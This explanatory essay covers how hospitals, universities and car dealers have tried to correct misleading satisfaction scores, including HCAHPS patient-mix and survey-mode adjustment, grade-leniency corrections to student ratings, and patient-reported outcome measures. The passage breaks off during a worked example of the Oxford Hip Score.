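# Institutional remedies for distorted satisfaction scores, and how well they worked

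## What goes wrong with satisfaction scores, and what would count as a fix?

A satisfaction score is a number that summarizes what patients, students or customers say about a service they received. Hospitals, universities, insurers and service firms use these scores to compare organizations, advise the public and set staff pay. The quality of a hospital's care or a lecturer's teaching is hard to measure, so managers and regulators measure approval and use it as a proxy for quality.

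Institutions that found their satisfaction scores misleading have tried several repairs. They have adjusted the scores statistically, rewritten or deleted questions, enforced rules on how surveys are run, combined the scores with other measures, asked different people to judge, and in some cases stopped tying money or promotion to the results. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they train models on people's ratings of answers, and some of these repairs have counterparts in AI training.

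### The surveys

American hospitals are rated through a patient survey called HCAHPS (the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, launched the survey in October 2006 and published the first results in March 2008. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), hospitals or the survey firms they hire contact a random sample of adult patients between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge and ask them 32 questions. Twenty-two are about the stay itself, including communication with nurses, the cleanliness of the building and an overall rating. The usual summary is the top-box score, the percentage of respondents who choose the most positive answer.

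Since July 2007, most hospitals have had to submit HCAHPS data to receive their full annual payment increase, and since October 2012 the survey results have also affected payment, according to *HCAHPS*, CMS's public overview. The survey now supplies 25 percent of a hospital's total score in Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, the program that ties a portion of Medicare payment to quality measures. For fiscal years 2027 to 2029, CMS will count only six dimensions of the survey in that score while it phases in revised questions (Kovanda 2026, *CAHPS Insider*).

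Universities have two kinds of survey. Student ratings, often called student evaluations of teaching, are questionnaires that students usually fill in during the last weeks of a course, before they know their final grades. Department heads and promotion committees consult the results when deciding on contracts and tenure. The National Student Survey (NSS) covers whole degree programs in the United Kingdom. The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, manages it and invites every final-year undergraduate to respond. The 2026 round ran from 7 January to 30 April, and 71.8 percent of students answered, according to the Office for Students' *National Student Survey 2026* (2026). The published score is the share of respondents who gave one of the two most positive answers.

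Applicants, league-table compilers and governments use the NSS. It also feeds into the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF), England's official rating of universities' teaching. In June 2026 the regulator, the Office for Students, set out the next version of the TEF in *Future approach to quality regulation* (2026). NSS-based indicators will count toward each university's rating for student experience, and universities rated Bronze or Requires improvement will face limits on growth in student numbers, though the regulator has not yet decided how automatic the limit will be for Bronze. The government also plans to link tuition fee increases to the ratings.

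Car makers survey buyers soon after a sale, and the scores affect individual staff. Jones, who worked in dealerships for 12 years, reports in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* that targets of 95 percent or higher are common, and that a salesperson who misses the target can lose a bonus worth more than a third of her earnings. In his example, a saleswoman gets six surveys at 95 percent and one at 90 in a month, so her average is 94 and she misses the target. Dealerships with good scores also get more of the cars that buyers want and, from some manufacturers, larger bonuses. Call centers often use a similar system. Callers receive a short automated survey soon after hanging up, and supervisors use the average to rank agents.

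### Three faults

All these scores are confounded, because answers depend on who responds and how the surveyor asks, as well as on the service. In the 2026 NSS, students who answered by telephone were on average 1 percentage point more positive than students who answered online, and up to 5 points more positive on some questions. A university that reaches more of its students by phone may therefore score slightly higher without teaching any better. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because students who answer by phone may differ from those who answer online. CMS avoided this problem with an experiment, described in its *Mode & Patient-Mix Adj*. For the 2006 version, it took 27,229 discharges from 45 hospitals and randomly assigned equal numbers of patients within each hospital to four ways of answering. Differences in the answers could then be attributed to the method, apart from chance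 variation.

Some gaps between groups reflect real differences in experience, though. *National Student Survey 2026 finds students’ views of their experiences* (Office for Students, 2026) reports that disabled students were less positive than others on every theme of the survey, and in it the regulator's chief executives treat this as a sign of worse experiences. A correction that removed this gap would hide those worse experiences.

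Satisfaction scores can also go wrong when respondents answer honestly but know too little to judge the quality that matters. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Xinxiang Chen compared satisfaction, death rates and technical quality at more than 3,000 American hospitals between 2007 and 2010. *Hospitality, not medical care, drives patient satisfaction* (Dean, 2020) reports that satisfaction was only 2 percentage points lower at the hospitals with the highest death rates than at those with the lowest, but varied by nearly 27 points with how well nurses communicated. Patients notice cold food and noisy rooms, but they are sometimes unconscious during the care that determines whether they survive, and those who die are not surveyed.

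The contrast between 2 and 27 probably exaggerates the difference, because patients rate both the nurses and the hospital, so a patient in a generous mood raises both scores, whereas death rates come from records. Even so, 2 points is very little. Medicare did not start tying payments to patients' answers until October 2012, so those payments cannot have caused the weak link between satisfaction and survival.

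Payments can produce a fault of their own. A Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the weakening of the link between a proxy and what it stands for once someone rewards people on the proxy. They may change the service in ways that raise the score and serve nobody. A former sales manager told Jones that he sometimes turned away an unhappy customer altogether, since it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for one bad one. Or they may leave the service alone and work on the survey. A Nevada dealer explained one method in WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys*: staff who know that a buyer is unhappy write down a wrong address, and the questionnaire never arrives. (His own stores, he added, do not do this.)

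The best figures on how often car dealers try to influence their satisfaction scores are old. TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) drew on a poll of about 1,700 new-car buyers, and David Ensing, a researcher at the survey firm Maritz Research, later reviewed the answers. About 28 percent of buyers said the dealer had asked for perfect scores without begging, and 8 percent said the dealer had begged. Only 2 percent said the dealer wanted the blank form so that staff could fill it in. The most common request, mentioned by 36 percent, was for a chance to fix any problem before the buyer reported it, which Ensing points out many people would call good service. The same bonus can encourage both real effort and faked scores.

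Over seven years, the previous coordinator of the National Student Survey (NSS) in England investigated 30 claims that university staff had tried to get students to inflate their ratings, according to Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability*. Researchers suspected that these claims were part of a wider problem. The regulator found no need to suppress any results from the 2026 survey on these grounds, which could mean that coaching is now rare or that few people report it.

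Limited knowledge and Goodhart effects can also reinforce each other. If patients can see an atrium with a waterfall but not infection control, a hospital that needs a better score has an incentive to spend on the atrium. Young and Chen found higher satisfaction and lower medical quality where hospitals faced more competition. The economics blog post *Patients as Consumers in the Market for Medicine* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) accepted the finding about what patients notice but called the claim about medical quality weaker, because most economic studies find that competition modestly improves hospital quality.

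### Why one cure will not do

Patient-mix adjustment corrects a hospital's score for patient traits that affect answers and that the hospital does not control. Analysts estimate how much poor health, for example, lowers ratings across all hospitals, then give points back to hospitals with many patients in poor health. This deals with confounding. But if one hospital's nurses start asking patients for top marks and its score rises by 5 points, the adjustment removes none of the increase, because the patients are no older or sicker than before. The adjustment also doesn't correct for patients' limited knowledge, since even a perfectly adjusted score reflects only what patients could see.

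Fixing one problem can also leave others in place. Even a perfectly enforced ban on coaching would leave patients just as ignorant of death rates, and it would not change the telephone effect. Replacing patients with expert judges may solve the problem of ignorance, but experts with a stake in the result can slant their judgments too.

Larger samples look like an all-purpose answer. What they improve is reliability, the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences and not chance. In its simplest form

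reliability = V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance between hospitals in the scores they would get if every patient answered, E is the variance between individual patients' answers and n is the number of surveys. Take an invented case in which about 70 percent of patients choose the top answer and hospitals' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then V is 25 and E is about 2,100. With 25 completed surveys, the minimum at which CMS publishes a hospital's results, reliability is 0.23, so more than three-quarters of the variation between hospitals of that size would be noise. With 100 surveys it is 0.54, and with 400 it is 0.83.

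The precision gained from more surveys is well worth having, but it fixes none of the three faults. If some dealerships coach their customers every month and others never do, the resulting difference in their scores is stable. More surveys will measure that difference more precisely, and the scores may even become more reliable.

### Changing the measure or easing the pressure

One kind of remedy changes the measure, through adjustments, new questions, audits, extra indicators or different judges. The other reduces the optimization pressure on it, meaning how strongly pay, promotion or regulation pushes people to raise the score.

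Ensing's advice to car makers includes both kinds of fix. To protect the measure, he recommends verifying customers' contact details and phoning a random few to ask whether anyone had pressured them. To ease the pressure on staff, he suggests graduated bonuses instead of all-or-nothing ones, and awards once or twice a year, so that a handful of surveys can't decide the outcome. The case of the saleswoman who averaged 94 shows why this might work. She lost her whole bonus because one customer's 90 put her below a hard target of 95. A sliding scale would have reduced her bonus only slightly, so she would have had much less reason to plead with customers.

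Some remedies belong to both families. Basing a bonus on sales as well as satisfaction broadens what is measured and reduces how much any one survey affects the bonus. Ensing recommends this partly because a dealer who earns money for sales is less likely to turn buyers away.

Easing the pressure for high scores has a drawback, because firms had a reason to apply it. In *Customer Satisfaction Incentives*, Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt (1994) consider employees who may have shorter time horizons than the firm. A salesman who expects to leave next year has little reason to care whether a customer comes back, and pay that depends on satisfaction gives him one.

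### Four tests

A remedy can be sensible and popular without having done any good. Four questions help to tell the difference:

- Does the new score track the real goal better than the old one did?
- Does it resist manipulation by people with a stake in it?
- Did behavior or outcomes improve after the institution adopted it?
- What did it cost, including any information lost?

Institutions put most of their effort into preparing surveys, which only partly addresses whether the scores track the real goal. Before CMS launched HCAHPS, its partner, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, ran focus groups, a pilot in three states and cognitive interviews, in which researchers check how people understand a question. The Office for Students' *Review of the NSS* describes similar preparation by the bodies behind the NSS, including a pilot of two versions of the questionnaire, before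 they changed its questions and response scales in 2023. This careful work can establish that students understand the wording. Checking whether their answers track the real goal requires an outside measure, such as death rates for hospitals or later exam results for teaching. A pilot also reveals little about how staff will behave once money depends on the scores.

Remedies for distorted scores can also remove useful information, and that loss is easy to miss. American hospitals no longer learn from HCAHPS how patients rated the control of their pain, because CMS removed those questions. According to the Office for Students' *National Student Survey*, students in England have not answered the NSS question on overall satisfaction since 2023, while students in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland still do, so the four nations can no longer be compared on it. Under the new TEF, a university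 with too little NSS data will receive no rating for student experience. This is statistically prudent, but it leaves applicants to small colleges with less information.

The hardest question to answer is whether behavior or outcomes improved, because better service and better coaching of respondents both raise the score. In 2026, 88.1 percent of students in England responded positively on teaching, up from 86.9 percent the year before, and the regulator's chief executives credited the universities' hard work. They may well be right, but the figures would look the same if lecturers had only become better at asking students for good ratings.

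Most institutions never checked whether their remedy worked. Many introduced it everywhere at once, which left no untreated group for comparison, and then moved on to the next revision. The Office for Students is a partial exception because it evaluated the 2023 round of the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF). It concluded that concern for reputation had, by itself, driven only limited improvement, and it responded by putting more weight on the ratings.

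## Can statistical adjustment make scores fair?

Statistical adjustment changes how scores are calculated but leaves the questionnaire and the rewards as they are. Patient-mix adjustment, for example, raises the scores of hospitals with sicker patients. The TEF's benchmarks for universities and the corrections for answer length and style in AI evaluation are based on the same idea. American hospitals are the easiest case to study, because CMS publishes nearly every number in the calculation.

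### Correcting for who the patients are

CMS adjusts a hospital's score for its patients with this formula:

y′ = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + a₂(h₂ − m₂) + … + a₂₁(h₂₁ − m₂₁)

Here y is the hospital's score on one measure, already corrected for survey mode, and y′ is the adjusted score. Each h is the hospital's average on one patient trait, m is the national average on that trait, and a is the correction in points per unit of difference between h and m. The 21 terms cover education, self-rated physical and mental health, language spoken at home, age, sex and type of care, whether the stay was planned, and how quickly patients answered. A hospital whose patients match the national average on all of them gets no adjustment.

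According to CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026), each step down a five-step scale of self-rated health makes a patient 5.12 percentage points less likely to give the hospital a top-box rating of 9 or 10 out of 10. To offset this, CMS adds 5.12 points to a hospital's score for each step by which its average patient's health is below the national average.

Take an invented hospital in a poor district. Its patients are a little sicker than average, fewer of them planned their stay, and they have less schooling. On the overall hospital rating, these three traits produce the following corrections:

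| Trait | Hospital (h) | Nation (m) | Coefficient (a) | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated health (1 = excellent, 5 = poor) | 3.2 | 2.959 | +5.12 | +1.23 |
| Planned stay | 10% | 20.35% | −7.18 | +0.74 |
| Education (1 = 8th grade or less, 6 = more than a 4-year degree) | 3.3 | 3.773 | +2.92 | −1.38 |

If the hospital is average in everything else, it gains about 0.6 points. CMS adds points for illness and unplanned stays but subtracts most of them for education, because patients with less education tend to rate hospitals generously. CMS rounds published scores to whole percentages, so the adjustment would raise the published score from 70 to 71 for a hospital at 70.2 but leave it at 71 for a hospital at 70.6.

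Adjustment can change scores much more at hospitals with an unusual mix of patients. Patients who speak Spanish at home are 13.27 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar English speakers to give a 9 or 10. They make up 4.52 percent of respondents nationally. If they made up half of a hospital's respondents, CMS would subtract about 6 points from its rating to adjust for language alone.

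Adjusting for how quickly patients answered also helps hospitals that work hard to reach reluctant patients. Patients who answer late tend to be less positive, so without the adjustment these hospitals would lower their own scores. CMS ranks each month's responses by speed and divides each rank by the number of patients in the sample. The result averages 13.93 percent nationally. A hospital where 40 percent of patients respond would average about 20 percent, and with a coefficient of 0.16 per percentage point, the adjustment would add roughly 1 point to its score.

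*Mode and Patient-mix Adjustment of the CAHPS® Hospital Survey (HCAHPS)* (2008), the paper behind the adjustment method, concluded that hospitals' scores needed no further correction for patients who did not respond. Its test used details from hospital records, such as those patients' age, sex, type of care and whether they left against medical advice. If satisfied patients are more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones of the same age and illness, these records would not show it.

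### Phone, mail and web

Hospitals choose how to survey their patients. CMS tested the effects of that choice in a 2006 experiment, in which 7,555 patients completed the survey. The share who said nurses always communicated well was 4.0 percentage points higher by phone than by mail, and the share who said the hospital was always quiet was 6.3 points higher. When patients used a telephone keypad to answer an automated survey, the share reporting quiet was 10.2 points higher than by mail. CMS subtracts these differences from hospitals' scores, so a hospital that surveys by phone and gets 84.2 percent on nurse communication ends up with 80.2 percent.

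The correction for survey method is credible because CMS assigned patients to each method at random. CMS uses mail as the reference only because it is the most common. Nobody knows whether patients rate too generously by phone or too harshly by mail, so the correction makes scores comparable but not necessarily more accurate.

A few points can change a hospital's rank substantially because hospitals' scores lie close together. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 4-point bonus lifts a hospital from the middle of the ranking to about the 79th percentile. Elliott, Zaslavsky, Goldstein and colleagues (2009) analyzed the experiment in *Effects of Survey Mode, Patient Mix, and Nonresponse* and found that some mode effects were equivalent to more than 30 percentile points in hospital rankings. Mode effects were also generally larger than the combined effects of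 patient mix. Without the mode adjustment, a hospital could have raised its rank by switching to phone surveys.

One correction can serve every hospital because the mode effects varied little from one hospital to another. They have been less steady over time. CMS ran new experiments in 2016 and 2021, and CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustment* (2022) lists the corrections from both. Set beside those of 2006, some of them look like this, in top-box points relative to mail:

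| Measure and mode | 2006 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse communication, phone | −4.0 | −4.2 | −5.1 |
| Communication about medicines, phone | −3.9 | −1.7 | −6.3 |
| Nurse communication, mail with phone follow-up | −0.3 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Staff responsiveness, mail with phone follow-up | +0.1 | −3.4 | +1.7 |

The phone effect on ratings of nurses barely moved in 15 years. The correction for mail with phone follow-up went from almost nothing to more than 3 points and back again. Some of that is probably sampling error, since a single phone effect in 2006 carried a standard error of somewhere around 1 to 1.5 points. Either way, a hospital that used mail with phone follow-up in 2022 lost 3.4 points on staff responsiveness, and the next year the same method earned it 1.7. (CMS's October 2026 note on patient mix still sends readers to the 2008 paper for the mode adjustments, which looks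 like a leftover.)

The 2021 experiment, at 46 hospitals, also tested surveys that start with an email. These raise response rates, but hospitals don't have an email address for every patient. Patients without one get the letter or phone call after a delay, and may differ from other patients in other ways, so CMS corrects the two groups separately. For patients with an email address whose hospital follows up by mail, the correction on nurse communication is −1.5 points, compared with −5.4 for patients reached only by phone. Elliott, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Updated Adjustment of the HCAHPS Survey for New Modes of Survey Administration*, found that most of the new corrections were small, some raising scores and others lowering them, although the large ones still involve the phone.

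For now, the mode adjustment affects a minority of hospitals. Before web surveys were introduced, about 85 percent used mail alone, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2025), and their scores needed no correction. For the others, the adjustment works about as well as an adjustment can, because CMS knows which mode each hospital used, measured the effect of mode by experiment, and has repeated the experiment twice.

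The 2021 data also led CMS to adjust for planned stays. Elliott, Beckett and colleagues found that patients with planned stays reported better experiences than otherwise similar patients, even after the existing adjustments. From January 2025, CMS asked patients whether they had planned the stay. It dropped the old question about admission through the emergency room, according to CMS's *What's New*.

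### Grades and ratings at the University of Washington

Universities face a harder version of the problem. The University of Washington adjusts its student ratings for three circumstances: why students took the course, how large the class was, and what grades they expected. For the question about the course as a whole, the formula is

adjusted median = raw median − (2.487 + 0.003292 × ER − 0.143 × LS + 0.337 × RG − 3.8829)

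ER is the percentage of students who took the course for their major or minor, as an elective or for some other reason, rather than to meet a program or distribution requirement. LS is the natural logarithm of class size. RG, for relative grade, is the class's average answer, on a seven-point scale, when asked whether they expect a higher or lower grade than in their other courses. The part of the bracket before 3.8829 is the rating that the regression predicts for such a class, and the university subtracts the amount by which this prediction exceeds the 3.8829 baseline.

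Suppose a class of ten has a raw median of 4.55. All ten chose the course or needed it for their major, and their average expected relative grade is 4.5. By the university's rounded table, the class loses 0.10 for enrollment reason and 0.14 for its small size, and gains 0.11 because its students expect rather modest grades. The adjusted median is 4.42. (Without the intermediate rounding it comes to 4.43.)

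Expected grades affect the correction most. When the relative grade rises from 3.5 to 5.5, the correction falls by 0.68, from +0.45 to −0.23. An increase from 5 to 100 students changes it by only 0.43.

In data from more than 25,000 classes, the three circumstances together explain 20 percent of the variation between classes (R² = 0.20). When a regression explains a share R² of the variation, what is left over correlates with the original scores at √(1 − R²), so the adjusted and raw scores correlate at √0.80, or 0.89. This high correlation therefore isn't evidence that the adjustment hardly matters or does little harm. It would be the same if the university had removed only distortion or only differences in teaching quality.

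Adjustment can still move individual courses a long way in the rankings. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleague Gerald Gillmore, whose research prompted the university's formula, tried a similar adjustment on 254 courses. They report in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings* (1997) that about 10 percent of the courses moved up or down the ranking by more than three tenths of its length. Some courses near the middle ended up in the top or bottom tenth.

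### Do lenient graders buy good ratings?

Whether those moves were improvements depends on why classes that expect higher grades give higher ratings. Good teaching could raise both, and so could motivated students, who work hard and enjoy the course. Students might also take a good grade as a sign that the course was good, or reward a generous grader. Greenwald and Gillmore looked for patterns in the University of Washington's data that would distinguish these explanations.

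They found that students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings even within a single class, where everyone has the same instructor. The link was stronger for grades relative to a student's usual ones than for the grades themselves, which weakens the idea that good students are just happier in every class. Within the same class, students with higher grades also rated the instructor's handwriting as more legible, the instructor's voice as more audible and the classroom equipment as better. Students reported working less in classes where they expected higher grades, the opposite of what one would expect if high grades came from hard work and good teaching.

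Greenwald and Gillmore argue that only lenient grading predicts all four patterns. They estimate that an instructor whose grades went from one standard deviation below the university's average to one above it would gain about one standard deviation in ratings. That is enough to move from the 31st percentile to the 69th.

Marsh and Roche interpret the link between grades and ratings very differently in *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective* (1997), published in the same issue of *American Psychologist*. They argue that grades partly reflect learning, so valid ratings would correlate with them. Students in one class learn different amounts, and the same teaching may suit some better than others, which could explain why those with better grades are more satisfied.

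Marsh and Roche's best evidence comes from courses in which several instructors teach separate sections and all students take the same final exam, which largely removes the effect of each instructor's own grading standards. In a review of 41 such studies, the average correlation between exam results and ratings of the instructor was 0.45. Marsh and Roche put the usual correlation between expected grades and ratings at about 0.20. They reason that if learning alone can account for a correlation that large, leniency can explain little of it.

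Marsh and Roche also had doubts about the experiments that seemed to show that lenient grading raises ratings. In several of these, researchers deceived students about their grades, and in one they assigned grades at random. A student who has just received an undeserved poor grade may be angry, so that student's rating is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary generous marking. In a laboratory study that Marsh and Roche consider sounder, students watched a recorded lecture, took a test, received grades on stricter or more lenient scales and then rated a similar lecture. The grading scale had only weak and inconsistent effects on the ratings.

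The evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. The handwriting result is hard to explain by learning, since everyone in the room saw the same blackboard. But it appeared only between students in the same class, while the formula corrects differences between classes. Classes with higher expected grades did not rate their instructors' handwriting any better than other classes did, though the test covered just 66 courses and could have missed a modest effect. The role of workload is also disputed. At Washington, the classes with high expected grades had lighter workloads, while Marsh and Roche report that harder courses generally get somewhat better ratings.

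Later data from a French university support Greenwald and Gillmore. Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, analyzed 23,001 ratings of 379 instructors who taught sections of six compulsory first-year courses. Section instructors gave interim grades, which students knew before they filled in the ratings. All sections of a course took the same final exam, and the exams were graded anonymously in five of the six courses. Average ratings correlated at 0.16 with interim grades but only 0.04 with exam results. If ratings rose with grades because both reflected learning, ratings should have correlated at least as strongly with exam results. Both correlations are small, though, and 0.04 is far below the 0.45 in the older review.

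Suppose two instructors, Adams and Baker, teach classes of the same size, with the same mix of reasons for enrolling, and each has a raw median of 4.0. Adams's students expect a relative grade of 5.0, and Baker's expect 4.0. Leaving aside the other two corrections, which are equal for both, the formula adjusts Adams's score to 3.94 and Baker's to 4.28.

If Adams grades leniently, the adjustment is fair, because Baker earned the same ratings without that help. But if Adams's students expect better grades because she taught them more, the formula puts the better teacher 0.34 points behind. Marsh and Roche object that a correction for expected grades removes some of the effect of good teaching. Both explanations are probably partly right, in which case the right coefficient lies somewhere between zero and 0.337, but ratings and expected grades alone can't show where. The University of Washington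 concedes that the adjusted scores will not be valid for every class, but defends them as more accurate across all classes.

The correction weakens one bad incentive, because an instructor who inflates grades loses some of the resulting gain in ratings. But it may create a new one. The formula uses the grades students expect when they fill in the form, so an instructor could keep expectations low until then and grade generously afterward. This could easily backfire if students who fear low grades give poor ratings.

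Marsh and Roche point out that students in small classes report better discussion and closer contact with the instructor, and that instructors rating their own teaching report the same. So small classes are probably better in these respects, and the higher ratings are accurate. It may still be unfair to judge instructors on the class sizes they were assigned. A promotion committee therefore has good reason to want scores adjusted for class size, while a student choosing between a seminar and a lecture is better off with the raw scores.

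### A bias that moves around

Boring, Ottoboni and Stark reject any adjustment for the instructor's gender. In the French data, male instructors received higher ratings than female instructors, although the men's students did slightly worse on the final exams. The preference for men came mainly from male students.

They also reanalyzed a small American experiment in which two teaching assistants, a man and a woman, each taught one section of an online course under their own name and another under the other's. Students never met them. On a five-point scale, students rated the assistant they believed to be a man 0.80 points higher for promptness, although both assistants returned work at the same time. Here the preference seemed to come from the female students, who gave the supposed man an overall score 0.79 points higher, compared with a difference of 0.17 among male students.

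A university that added a fixed amount to every woman's score would raise some women's scores too much and others' too little, depending on who was in the class. Boring and colleagues conclude that adjusting for the bias is impossible because it depends on so many things, including the subject, the question and the students' gender.

Their evidence for the bias is stronger than their evidence for how much it varies. Only 43 students returned ratings in the American experiment, and neither of the overall differences above for men and women was statistically significant on its own.

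Across the French subjects, the correlation between ratings and the instructor being male ranged from 0.04 in political science to 0.11 in history, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. A large university could estimate its own correction, with separate terms for students' gender and for subject. It would need years of data, and it could not use another university's correction instead. An American hospital, by contrast, can use the phone correction from an experiment at 45 other hospitals.

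### Can adjustment hide worse care?

Patient-mix adjustment assumes that sicker patients give lower ratings because they are sick. They might also give lower ratings because nurses attend to them less well. The adjustment coefficient combines both effects, so CMS adds back the lost points whatever the cause.

CMS limited this problem when it developed the model by including a separate term for each hospital in the regression, so the coefficients came from comparing patients within the same hospital. If poor patients are unhappy because they mostly end up in bad hospitals, that difference stays out of the coefficients and the bad hospitals keep their low scores.

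Adjustment can hide neglect that is common to all hospitals. Suppose that patients in poor health are 10 points less likely than others to give a top rating at nearly every hospital, purely because staff everywhere are slower to help them. The regression would attribute those 10 points to the patients, and it would raise the score of a hospital with many such patients even though that hospital treats them as badly as the others do. At a hospital where the gap was 20 points, the adjustment would offset only 10 of them, and the other 10 would still lower its score.

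The language coefficients suggest that adjustment may hide real failures in care. Patients who speak Chinese at home are 7.61 points more likely than similar English speakers to give the top answer on how restful the hospital was, but 5.35 points less likely to report that nurses always communicated well. A general reluctance to give top marks would lower both scores. Translation or different expectations might explain the pattern, but so might a shortage of interpreters. If interpreters are the cause, CMS is giving hospitals back points they lost through a problem they could fix.

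Self-rated health has a further weakness, because patients report it after they leave. If a hospital discharges patients sicker than it should, they will report worse health, and CMS will add points to the hospital's score for that as well.

Dropping the adjustment would be worse for many patients, because Medicare would then pay hospitals less for admitting sick people and hospitals would have a reason to avoid them. A better safeguard is to publish each group's unadjusted answers next to the adjusted total, much as the Office for Students reports disabled students' answers separately. Readers could then use the total to compare hospitals and still see where a group's answers differ.

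### Unfair without any bias

Even a perfect adjustment would leave many people misjudged. *Unbiased, Reliable, and Valid Student Evaluations Can Still Be Unfair* (Esarey and Valdes, 2020) simulated unbiased ratings that were moderately correlated with teaching quality. In the simulation, more than a quarter of the instructors rated in the bottom fifth were better than the median teacher.

A rough calculation shows how little adjustment can do about this. If ratings and quality both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.45, the figure from the studies of common exams, about 25 percent of instructors in the bottom fifth on ratings are above the median in quality. If the Washington formula works ideally, the 20 percent of variation it removes has nothing to do with teaching. The correlation then rises to 0.45/√0.80, or about 0.50, and the 25 percent falls to about 22 percent.

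The remaining errors come from other factors that make a class's ratings differ from the quality of its teaching, most of which no university records. Esarey and Valdes found that combining student ratings with other imperfect measures can give fairer results than using ratings alone.

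## Are questions about events and health better than questions about satisfaction?

Adjusting scores can't make up for what respondents don't know, so survey designers have also tried asking about things they do know. Experience items are questions about what happened, or how often. In patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs), patients report on their own health, usually before and after treatment.

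### From opinions to events

A satisfaction survey might ask patients how satisfied they were with the nurses. The current HCAHPS survey asks "how often did nurses explain things in a way you could understand?", and patients choose never, sometimes, usually or always. It also asks how often nurses listened carefully and how often they showed courtesy and respect, and it repeats all three questions for doctors.

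Surveys ask about events mainly to remove the effect of expectations. Suppose two patients share a room, and the nurses explain things clearly to both on most days. The patient who expected little may be delighted, and the one who expected a private clinic may be disappointed, but if the survey asks how often the nurses explained things clearly, both should answer "usually". Gratitude for a successful operation and a bad mood on the day the survey arrives should also affect the answers less.

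The new wording removes only part of this. Whether a nurse listened "carefully" is still a matter of opinion, and patients answer from memory, days or weeks after going home. They probably still answer politely too, which may be why they still rate nurses' communication higher by phone than by mail. A general impression can even affect answers about plain facts. In the online course that Boring and colleagues reanalyzed, students thought an instructor was more prompt when they believed the instructor was a man.

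"Always" is also a harder standard to meet over a longer stay. If each nursing shift has a 95 percent chance of passing without a lapse, a patient who stays for 3 shifts has an 86 percent chance of seeing no lapses, and a patient who stays for 15 has a 46 percent chance. Patients don't count lapses this precisely, but longer stays could still lower a hospital's scores, and CMS does not adjust for length of stay.

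Answers differ from one question to the next. In the national averages from HCAHPS (2026), 86 percent of patients said nurses were always courteous and respectful, 77 percent said they always listened carefully, and 75 percent said they always explained things clearly. Only 49 percent said staff always described the possible side effects of a new medicine. A hospital with that last result knows it needs to work on explaining side effects, which it wouldn't learn from an overall rating of 7 out of 10.

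The figures for doctors, though, are 86, 78 and 75, nearly identical to those for nurses. Perhaps the two professions are equally good at each task. It seems at least as likely that patients rate "courtesy" more generously than "explaining", whether they are judging doctors or nurses. In that case, the 11-point gap between courtesy and explaining would be partly due to the wording of the questions.

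### A test of the wording in Flanders

*New Instrument to Measure Hospital Patient Experiences in Flanders* (Bruyneel, Tambuyzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a questionnaire with 27 items on eight topics, such as privacy, pain management and safe care. In 17 Belgian hospitals, 1,076 patients marked how far they agreed with each statement and also filled in HCAHPS.

They then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If patients judge privacy and pain management separately, the privacy items should form one group and the pain items another. The Flemish items formed only two groups, one about information and one containing nearly everything else. The same patients' HCAHPS answers separated cleanly into the seven topics the survey's designers intended.

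The Flemish team rewrote its survey to resemble HCAHPS, with answers ranging from "never" to "always". When 22,143 patients in 37 hospitals completed the new version, its questions fell into eight groups that largely matched the intended topics, and patients skipped far fewer questions than in the old one.

This is good evidence that the revised survey distinguishes better between aspects of care, but we can't attribute all of the improvement to the new answer scale, because the team also improved the sentences, merged some items, dropped the "not applicable" option and placed questions on the same topic next to each other. Grouping the questions could by itself make answers on a topic more similar. The original items also asked for agreement with statements about care, so the study did not test experience items against questions about satisfaction itself.

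Questions with clearer topics aren't necessarily more closely linked to clinical quality. In Young and Chen's hospital data, hospitals' scores for nurse communication and their overall ratings appear to be closely correlated, so ranking hospitals by one instead of the other would probably change little. Bruyneel and colleagues cite American and European research linking patients' experiences to deficiencies in hospitals' structures and processes. That is a reason to take questions about experience seriously, but it doesn't establish that they track quality better than questions about satisfaction do.

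The choice of topics matters as much as the wording. The patients and experts who helped design the Flemish survey agreed to leave out questions about hotel-like aspects of a hospital stay. By contrast, CMS added a group of items on how restful the hospital is to its latest revision of HCAHPS. This is defensible because sleep matters to sick people, but a hospital can now raise part of its score by making its corridors quieter. An experience item covers only the event it names. Clear explanations are valuable in themselves, but an institution that wants to know about surgical results has to ask different questions.

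### Measuring the change in health

In patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs), patients describe their pain, movement and ability to do everyday tasks, which they know better than anyone else. OHE, a London institute for health economics, notes that league tables of survival after surgery reveal little about the health of the vast majority of patients. Nearly everyone survives a hip replacement, and patients have one because they want to walk without pain.

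The Oxford Hip Score, one of the questionnaires used in England, has 12 questions on matters such as pain at night, climbing stairs and putting on socks. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, so the total runs from 0 for the worst hip to 48 for the best. Take an invented patient, Mrs. Ellis, who has her operation at an invented hospital called Northside:

1. Before the operation she fills in the questionnaire and scores 17.
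2. About six months afterward she fills in the same questionnaire and scores 39, a gain of 22 points.
3. Analysts use national data to predict the final score of a patient with her age, starting score and other illnesses. Say the prediction is 38. She did 1 point better than expected.
4. They average these differences over all of Northside's patients and add the national average gain.

In simplified form:

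adjusted gain = national average gain + average of (actual final score − predicted final score)

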